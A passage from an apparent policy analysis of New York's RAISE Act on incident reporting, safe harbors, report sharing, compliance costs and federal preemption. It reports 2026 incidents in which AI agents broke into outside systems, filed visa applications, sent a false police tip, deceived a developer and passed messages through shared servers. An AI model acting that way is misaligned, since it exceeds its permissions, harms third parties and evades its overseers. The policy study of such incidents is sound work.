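In the hospital example, thieves used a stolen model in an attack that killed a patient. The patient's family could sue the developer for negligence, and their lawyers would ask the company for its copy of the follow-up report. The public-records exemption would not protect that copy, because it governs how an agency answers requests from the public and does not make a document privileged in court. If the company had written in the report that nobody read an alert on the first night, the family could normally use that statement against it. American courts generally do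 not accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, so the list of corrective steps would be less dangerous to the company than the account of the cause.

Having lawyers commission a company's investigation does not always keep it private. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the firm had worked under the direction of the bank's lawyers. The judge found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. If a state rule required the report, it would be even harder for a company to argue that the report was prepared for a lawsuit.

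The developer also has reason to avoid firm conclusions, because under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) it may still argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. A company that blamed its own unread alert in the second month would find it awkward to blame the former contractor in the second year. Hoefer observes that a report setting out what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Matias and Zhang think the Act already gives some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting.

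A company this size has less to fear from penalties under the Act than from lawsuits. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold for a large developer. Damages for a death, or for thousands of customers' losses, could be far higher. The Act also does not penalise a company merely for having an incident. The attorney general would need to show, for example, a late report, a false statement or a breach of the company's own framework. Protecting companies from state penalties alone would therefore make them only somewhat more candid.

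### Protection in aviation and cybersecurity

The Aviation Safety Reporting System encourages American pilots and other aviation workers to admit mistakes by having them send reports to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* describes how NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report and gives the reporter proof of filing. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was not deliberate and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot has had no other violation in the previous five years.

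The FAA also has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, according to Wei and Heim. They warn that voluntary reporting to a regulator fails if the prospect of fines deters people from taking part.

New York could not simply copy the pilots' scheme, which excludes accidents. Under the Act's current definition of an incident, the scheme would cover little beyond deception by a model. It would work much better with a wider duty to report near misses. The scheme also protects individuals, who may fear for their jobs and licences, whereas New York's reports come from companies with legal departments.

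American law protects the analysis of serious accidents more than the facts. In a civil suit for damages, the parties may use factual reports by National Transportation Safety Board investigators, but not the board's own accident report, which includes its finding of probable cause. A family can therefore use a factual report to prove that a warning light came on, but can't present the board's finding to the jury.

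The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act has the closest wording for DIGIT's purposes. It keeps a company's report out of evidence, along with any document the company created solely to prepare it. Regulators generally may not base enforcement on information they obtained only through the report. Logs, emails and alerts that existed anyway have no such protection. This boundary is sensible because it prevents a company from shielding an incriminating email by attaching it to a report.

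### The proposed safe-harbor pilot

In its September brief, GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting. A developer that came forward promptly and fully would face less legal risk from what it disclosed, and the government could see how that worked before making it permanent. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already proposed protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. For a voluntary system, it suggested a kind of bond that developers would pay at the start and get back in stages if they participated in good faith.

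A New York pilot could protect the parts of the follow-up report that cover the cause, the earlier warnings and the remaining uncertainty. To qualify, a developer would have to file on time, preserve its logs and correct its mistakes as it found them. It would lose the protection if it lied, hid an incident or caused one deliberately.

DIGIT could start part of this without the legislature, but it would need the attorney general's help because its rules cannot bind the attorney general or a court. The attorney general could announce that, for two years, the office would not seek penalties based only on those three parts. Keeping the three parts out of private lawsuits would require a statute, and even a statute would not bind the courts of other states.

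The pilot's safe harbor need only restrict the use of the report, so a company could still be held liable for negligence. In the hospital case, the family's lawyers could obtain the alert, question the engineer on duty and argue that the company should have cancelled the contractor's password. They would have to prove their case from the original evidence, as they would if there were no report. A safe harbor that forgave the conduct itself would have a serious fault, because a company could ignore warnings for months, confess to DIGIT and escape the consequences.

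One weakness of that answer is that lawyers can only ask for an alert if they suspect there was one, and the family may know much less about the company's systems than DIGIT does. So the pilot should require the developer to give the people it harmed a plain account of the facts, including any warning it received, and allow them to use that account in court. This would make the protection less valuable to the company, but a scheme that left victims worse off than they are now would be hard to defend.

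The pilot's success would also be hard to judge. With so few companies and incidents, a rise from two reports to four might be due to chance. A better test would be whether outside investigators later found important facts that the protected reports had left out.

### Which officials should receive a report

Section 1422 requires DIGIT to consider sending incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general, "as appropriate". The attorney general should automatically receive the facts of a serious incident, because the office could not otherwise enforce the Act. But if the office also received every frank account of earlier warnings, companies would write those accounts less candidly, knowing a prosecutor would read them. DIGIT should send those accounts only when it has grounds to suspect a lie, concealment or a deliberate breach. The attorney general could still demand the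 company's own records at any time.

Other states have nearly as strong a claim to see the reports, since a faulty model can cause harm in any state where it is used. California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet some duties through equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), but New York does not accept a report to another state in place of its own. Unless the states share reports, each will see only those that companies send to it.

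Narayan proposes that they exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, and argues that New York could do this without new legislation. The idea suits DIGIT particularly well because DIGIT is part of a financial regulator. Using a platform that already handles confidential files would also be quicker and probably safer than building a new one. However, California's reports go to an emergency-services office, which would need access to a system meant for financial regulators.

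Secrecy law is a bigger difficulty. Section 1422 allows DIGIT to send reports to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include other states, but it keeps those reports exempt only from New York's public-records law. California's exemption covers reports submitted under California's own statute, so it might not cover a report sent from New York. Before sharing a report, DIGIT should have a written agreement that names the exemption the other state will rely on. It could also let that state's officials read the report on the platform without downloading it.

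Federal agencies can offer expertise that no state has, especially when a foreign government steals a model's weights. The October guidance created voluntary channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies that wrote it. Hoefer reports that the White House task force has also asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for AI companies to report incidents. New York's exemption binds neither federal agencies nor California, although federal law has its own exemption for confidential business information. DIGIT should send urgent security matters to federal agencies immediately and share other matters under an agreement like the one with other states.

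### What other developers should learn

Matias and Zhang recount that after the Hugging Face breach became public, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. One company's report may prompt another to search its own logs.

But section 1422 lets DIGIT send reports only to government bodies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the separate channel that companies have, and distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. In information sharing, companies, researchers and governments continually exchange what they know, usually by choice and before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting starts with a particular event, goes only from company to authority, and is generally compulsory.

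The forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 that lets Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They can use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving their tests or safeguards. The forum designed the arrangement to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. The forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples that an outsider could check.

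The forum warns that companies will quickly share less if they fear penalties or lawsuits, so it opposes arrangements in which taking part in a sharing group triggers a duty to report. This is a fair concern about casual discussions. But a company that learns through the group that its own model has caused a reportable incident should still have to report it, because an exemption would give the best-informed companies the lightest duties.

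The forum would also leave near misses mostly to voluntary channels, which would help its members but not DIGIT, and would leave out developers such as xAI that are not on the list. Many of the people who need a warning do not build frontier models. Matias and Zhang note that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, often cannot see what happens to it after release. They want incident reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that put a model to use.

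DIGIT could fill this gap with short technical alerts. After the Hugging Face breach, it might have advised every developer and testing firm to look for servers where one agent can leave a file and another can read it. They could have acted on that without knowing whose agents had used such a server. DIGIT would write each alert itself and show it to the affected company before sending it out, so the company could point out any detail that would help an attacker.

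### The annual summary and the limits of anonymity

The public has no right to read the developers' reports, but it may get to read DIGIT's anonymised annual report. The statute requires DIGIT to send this report to the governor and legislative leaders and does not expressly require publication. However, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), a local radio station's account of the state's announcement, calls it a public report. DIGIT should publish it, since Subdivision 6 does not exempt it and the law already keeps trade secrets and security details out.

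Anonymity will be much harder to achieve because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires DIGIT to publish a list of registered large frontier developers. If the list has nine names, and the annual report mentions a model that deceived its developer during internal use and an outside evaluator who discovered this in the spring, readers might be able to work out which developer was involved.

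A reporter could start with the names of the nine companies. Their transparency reports must state how far outside evaluators took part, and these might show that four companies used none, which would leave five. If only two of the five were known to be testing a new model that spring, and one postponed its launch without explanation, most readers would conclude that the incident happened there. A rival could identify the company faster because it could rule itself out.

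The guess might also be wrong, and the company it named could correct it only by revealing what it had or had not reported. Removing the season and the evaluator would help, but each deletion would make the report less useful to legislators. Statistical agencies often withhold counts below a certain number, such as five, but if DIGIT did the same, it might have to withhold every count in its table.

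Combining several years of figures, or the figures from New York, California and Illinois, would give somewhat larger totals, but the three states would first have to avoid counting the same incident more than once. DIGIT should tell companies that it will not name them, which it can control, but it should not promise that nobody will identify them.

The annual report can give more detail about lessons than about incidents. The Act lets DIGIT include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so DIGIT could explain that agents had used shared servers to communicate, and how to prevent this, without identifying the company or the date.

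Anonymity has little point for serious incidents that are already public. Outside databases such as the AI Incident Database collect public accounts, but Wei and Heim write that these databases lack industry support and often lack the information others would need to learn from an incident. DIGIT could use section 1429 to require the developer to publish a short account of such an incident once it had made the repairs. The rule would need its own provision for redactions, because the Act's existing one applies only to documents that developers publish under section 1421.

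## Whether to make these duties compulsory

DIGIT could also adopt none of these rules and let developers decide how much to explain, as they did for most of 2026. The law already requires the initial report, so the open question is whether the state should also require the follow-up report, the list of near misses and the working documents.

### Why a state might compel disclosure

A developer holds nearly all the evidence about its models. Doctors can tell a drug regulator that a medicine is harming patients, but few people outside an AI company see its agents misbehave in testing.

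New York's legislature relied on a related argument in the findings of *S. 8828*, the Senate version of the amending bill. It accepted that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not every developer's information is "consistent and sufficient" and concluded that disclosure must be mandatory and standardised. GovAI and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also call for the law to require incident reports.

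Consistent reporting matters because much of the reports' value comes from studying them together. Hoefer suggests that insurers could use a body of reports to learn which controls reduce risk, and that standards bodies could see which precautions work. If companies report only the incidents they don't mind discussing, both groups will draw the wrong conclusions.

Competition gives companies a reason to be selective about what they report. A developer that admits its agent broke into a hospital's server may lose customers to a rival that had the same accident and said nothing. Anthropic itself reported its visa applications to the government, in the month it filed to sell shares to the public. According to Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that incident prompted the first "action" of the White House's AI task force. Another company that had found something similar in its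 own logs might well have decided to keep quiet.

A rule that binds every company would remove part of this disadvantage, but only if the state can catch companies that stay silent. Nobody has measured how much those companies gain from their silence.

### What companies disclosed without being told to

In 2025, before California's law took effect, the Future of Life Institute looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found no information about one at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may still have had procedures that they did not publish.

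The institute also printed two companies' answers to its survey question on incident response. OpenAI described formal response plans, on-call staff and the ability to withdraw a model update worldwide, which it had used when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. It named six internal functions that coordinate during an incident, from research to communications, but no outside authority. Its answer shows that a company can be well prepared to respond to an incident without having a plan to tell anyone outside the company. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had a protocol for contacting government agencies within 24 hours about particular kinds of risk.

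Companies did publish a good deal about misuse. The institute lists eight OpenAI reports between February 2024 and October 2025 on criminals, propagandists and state-backed groups that had abused its products, and two Anthropic reports from 2025. It found no comparable reports from Meta on frontier models. But the misuse reports show a company catching other people's bad behaviour, which is much more flattering than reporting that its own agent escaped.

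The incidents of 2026 were a harder test:

| Incident | How it came out |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | The victim published a notice; OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers five days later |
| Gemini's break-ins at three companies | Google told the public after nearly two months, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |
| Medicare portal breach | OpenAI emailed the agency at least 29 days after its own staff had documented the breach |
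| Four break-ins by Claude models | Anthropic disclosed them after searching its transcripts |
| Visa applications | Anthropic disclosed them after an internal audit |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic told the police nine days after finding it, and the public two days later |

The Gemini entry comes from Fischer and Presta. In four of the six cases, the developer was the first to disclose the incident. But the table can include only incidents that somebody disclosed, not any that a company successfully hid.

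All these disclosures also followed Hugging Face's notice of 16 July. OpenAI's agents had flooded the RubyGems registry two months earlier, but the public learned of it only after that notice. One victim's decision to publish probably did much to prompt the other disclosures, and a voluntary system should not depend on such luck.

Compulsory reporting also has an unimpressive record. California's law was in force throughout but missed the Hugging Face breach, and the EU's duty led to a report of that breach but not of the RubyGems flood. The evidence supports requiring more than the law does now, but it gives little assurance that companies will comply.

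### The objections and the replies

The federal government is the most powerful opponent of a mandate. On 29 September 2026 the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed an industry accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Under the same plan, the Director of National Intelligence may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

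Supporters of this approach can point out that OpenAI admitted METR to its offices and Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, though no rule required either. A legal minimum could even reduce such efforts if a company that once published fifty pages decided to file only a form. DIGIT could limit this risk by accepting a detailed published report in place of its own form, provided the report covered the same questions. The Act already allows this for transparency reports, as a developer complies if the required facts appear in a larger document such as a model card.

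An industry body could work if it had authority over its members. American stockbrokers have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, but firms that deal with the public generally have to join it, and a federal regulator supervises it. If AI companies could leave their industry body after a bad incident, it would lose the reports it most needed.

Another objection is that fixed rules become outdated quickly. The federal definition of a control incident appeared only in October 2026, and a list of events that DIGIT wrote in 2025 would probably have left out message boards for agents. This is a good reason to put details in a regulation, which DIGIT can amend, and to review them on a schedule. Senate bill S. 10456, which Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026, takes this approach to safety frameworks. It would require DIGIT to set minimum standards by July 2028 and review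 them every year in light of new incidents and technical advances. However, if the standards changed every year, companies would have to keep rewriting their procedures, and DIGIT would find it harder to compare one year's reports with the next.

Critics also expect developers to write compulsory reports defensively, since plaintiffs and prosecutors may read them. The risk is real for causes and missed warnings, but small for dates, model versions and the names of affected systems. Voluntary accounts can be inaccurate too. For example, OpenAI's email to the Australian agency was wrong about credentials.

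New York's technology companies have a narrower concern about differences between state laws. Their trade group, Tech:NYC (2025), did not oppose the final Act and welcomed the decision to bring it close to California's law, because this reduced the "patchwork" of state policies. But a follow-up duty that existed only in New York would restore some of the difference, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) already describes the Act as "another unique state standard". The best answer is a form that California and the EU would also accept.

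There is therefore a strong case for requiring developers to disclose the basic facts of serious incidents, where withholding them does the most harm and evasion is hardest. For near misses and working documents, the case depends much more on the drawbacks of compulsion.

### A worked estimate of the burden

The remaining objection is that compliance takes safety staff away from safety work. The estimate below is for one large developer and uses assumed figures, so a reader who disagrees with one can replace it:

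- An hour of staff time costs $250, including overheads, averaged across engineers and lawyers.
- A full follow-up report takes 800 hours: 250 to preserve evidence and build a timeline, 350 to find the cause, and 200 to write, review and update the report.
- A short entry in a list of near misses takes two hours.
- A full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year.

As a rough check on the 800 hours, METR spent 27 person-weeks, or about 1,100 hours, at Anthropic, though it was studying research speed rather than an incident.

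| Rule | Filings a year | Hours | Cost | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports under the current definition | 1 | 800 | $200,000 | 0.4 |
| Full reports under a wider trigger | 6 | 4,800 | $1.2 million | 2.7 |
| The same, with near misses as short entries | 6 reports and 500 entries | 5,800 | $1.45 million | 3.2 |
| The same, with a full report on every near miss | 506 | 404,800 | $101.2 million | 225 |

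One report a year under the current definition is a high estimate, given that no breakout clearly met it in 2026. Six a year under a wider trigger is slightly more than the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed. The number of near misses is the least certain figure, because it depends on how many agents a company runs and how closely it watches them.

The cost in the third row is about 0.3% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. OpenAI's search of old logs, at over $500,000 a day, would cost more than that in three days. The cost in the last row is a fifth of the same company's revenue, and the work would require more engineers than it could probably hire. A rule that counted near misses without limiting the work required for each one would therefore be unreasonable.

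These totals overstate what the rule adds, because a careful company investigates its accidents anyway. If only the writing, review and updates count, the third row falls to 2,200 hours and $550,000. But an hour's pay understates the loss when only a few people understand the system that failed. The 800 hours would take slightly more than one person working full time for the 120 days a developer would get to file its final report. Sending in existing plans would add little, perhaps 100 hours or $25,000 a year.

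The burden would be greater for a smaller developer. A company with 20 engineers would spend over 2% of its engineers' working year on a single report. DIGIT could reasonably begin with large developers, or let small ones file a shorter report.

DIGIT's own workload looks manageable. If nine large developers each filed six reports and 500 entries a year, and an official spent 40 hours on each report and 15 minutes on each entry, the reading would take about 3,300 hours, the work of a little under two full-time staff. The developers would pay for this.

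### How far DIGIT's power and the penalties reach

Section 1429 leaves some doubt about whether DIGIT may impose new duties or only "consider" them. Outside readers have mostly assumed that it may impose them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* treats the additional requirements as part of DIGIT's "direct rulemaking authority", and Wiley lists them among the regulations that DIGIT could issue. Neither analyses the word "consider", however. Senate bill S. 10456 avoids the doubt by providing that DIGIT "shall adopt regulations".

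New York's courts also limit how much policy an agency can make. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions written by a public health council. The council had balanced health against business interests without guidance from the legislature, which had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on a law. A rule on follow-up reports is much safer from such a challenge, because section 1429 mentions post-incident information and sets out what the rule must achieve. A duty to report near misses is riskier, because a developer could argue that DIGIT was reversing the legislature's choice of a narrow definition.

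If the rule survives, the next problem is enforcing it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to transmit a "compliant document" that the article requires. A document required by a valid regulation under section 1429 should count, although a developer could argue that the regulation, not the article, required it.

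Suppose a developer skips three four-weekly updates and the final report. If each omission is a separate violation, the maximum penalty is $10 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three). If a court treats them as one continuing failure, the maximum is $1 million. DIGIT should state in the rule that each update is a separate document with its own due date.

The penalties do not apply to smaller frontier developers, even for failing to file the initial report. DIGIT could extend the follow-up duty to them, but the attorney general could not seek these penalties if they ignored it.

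DIGIT also has power over large developers through the disclosure statement that each must file. Under section 1428, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could use it to ask how long a company keeps its logs, or who can shut down an agent at night. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. After a hearing, DIGIT can itself fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file one or to correct false information.

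Putting a whole incident report in the statement would be unwise. The items listed in section 1428 concern identity, ownership and contacts, and a court would probably expect any other questions to be similar. The statement also lacks the confidentiality that section 1422 gives to incident reports.

### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that force them to speak. Courts are usually lenient toward laws that make a business state plain facts about its own products, but stricter toward laws that demand an opinion on a disputed subject. American companies already have to report facts such as the side effects of medicines and injuries at work.

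Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court for the western states show that compulsory reporting can conflict with the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report to the state how they defined categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it found the same of a law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Those assessments went to officials and not to the public, so keeping reports confidential does not by itself resolve the conflict. Neither ruling binds the federal courts in New York.

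A follow-up report is easier to defend because it concerns an event rather than the company's views on lawful speech. The date of a break-in, the version of the model and the servers it entered are facts. The cause is more a matter of judgement, and a company might object to being required to describe its own model as "deceptive" or "dangerous". DIGIT can avoid most of this difficulty by asking what the model did and what evidence supports the company's explanation, and letting the company choose its own words.

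A duty to publish a report is more open to legal challenge than a duty to report to DIGIT. It makes the company tell its customers something, possibly in terms it disputes, and nobody can withdraw the statement if a court later strikes down the rule. But publication also lets outside researchers find mistakes that a small state office would miss. If DIGIT requires publication, it should limit the text to facts and write the duty separately, so that the duty to report confidentially survives if a court strikes down the duty to publish.

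The objection also has political support. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told officials to identify state laws that might compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop the federal government from coercing AI providers to "ban, compel, or alter content" for partisan or ideological reasons. A state rule about break-ins has little to do with that kind of coercion.

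### Whether federal law will displace the state's

The December 2025 order opposes state AI laws more generally. By Spangler's count, it mentions federal preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, a dozen times. It announced an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's policy, and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy". Governor Hochul called the president's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

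An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To strike down the RAISE Act, a court would have to find that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law, and there is still very little federal law for it to conflict with. The order has not stopped New York's preparations. In November, EconoTimes reported on the registration portal and the attorney general's new unit and mentioned no lawsuit against the Act.

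Congress could preempt the Act directly, and the administration has asked it to. A legislative blueprint that the White House released on 20 March 2026 centres on preempting state AI laws, according to iQuasar's *The White House Just Dropped the National AI Legislative Framework* (2026).

#### The FRONTIER Act

The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. It has three tiers:

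| Tier | Who is in it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue | Transparency reports, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | $50 million in revenue, and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | The same, plus a published framework, a yearly independent audit and registration |
| Very large | $5 billion and $10 billion on the same measures; roughly five companies | The same, plus continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

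The bill would override state law on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would remove both duties New York is considering, since a follow-up report is incident reporting and handing over safety plans is a form of transparency. But the federal replacement would be stronger in one important way, because theft of weights, deception of the developer and loss of control would be reportable even if no one was injured. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have qualified.

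The federal bill would require less explanation of incidents. A report would have to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether internal use was involved, with everything else left to later regulations. The bill also gives officials no power to demand documents. If Congress passed it unchanged, New York's follow-up duty would end before a federal one existed. The bill has no provision for what happens to preemption if a court strikes down the federal duties. If only the preemption survived, no government in the United States could require the reports.

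The bill had not become law by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

#### The White House's demand

The administration preferred not to regulate, but in October its Super Intelligence Force, the task force that responded to the visa applications, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. The task force adopted its charter in the middle of that month, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

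Congress has passed no statute that defines the incidents or sets a penalty for failing to report them, so the warning is not a mandate, even though it sounds like one. A company that wants federal contracts or goodwill may still comply.

By mid-November the task force had moved towards incentives. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This is not a binding rule, and federal agencies cannot excuse a company from New York's penalties or from a private lawsuit. The administration evidently agrees with New York that the government needs to know about incidents, but they disagree about which government should receive the reports and whether the law should require them.

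#### The federal-equivalence clause

The RAISE Act already allows for a federal system, since DIGIT may let developers meet an equivalent or stricter federal standard for initial reports instead of New York's. DIGIT can designate a law, regulation or guidance document as that standard, provided it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

Because guidance documents are included, a developer can violate New York law by failing to follow voluntary federal guidance, if DIGIT has designated that guidance and the developer has opted in. DIGIT is unlikely to designate the October guidance in its present form, because it concerns control incidents and would not cover, for example, a death caused by thieves who stole a model's weights. The White House's demand for immediate disclosure is stricter than the 72-hour deadline, but DIGIT would need a document that states a standard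 rather than only a warning.

The clause does not cover follow-up reports or safety plans, but section 1429 does not prevent DIGIT from adding a similar clause to its own rule. A full federal report, if one ever exists, would then satisfy New York's reporting requirement too. This would also address much of the complaint about a patchwork of rules.

### The British recommendation

Britain is considering the same question. It has one of the world's most experienced government testing bodies, the AI Security Institute, but no legislation on frontier AI safety. On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps, and recommended action on all of them. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) explains that the institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which does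 not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

Beyond reporting, the committee suggests that Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and it lists the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment as another gap. Its recommendations do not bind the government, which normally replies to such reports within two months. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. A British duty would therefore probably have to apply to companies that do business in Britain, much as New York's applies to models developed or used in the state.

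In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. If more countries legislate, a developer could have to report the same incident to New York, California, the EU and Britain, each with its own definition and deadline. Complying would cost far more than the estimate for New York alone, unless the governments first agree on a common form.
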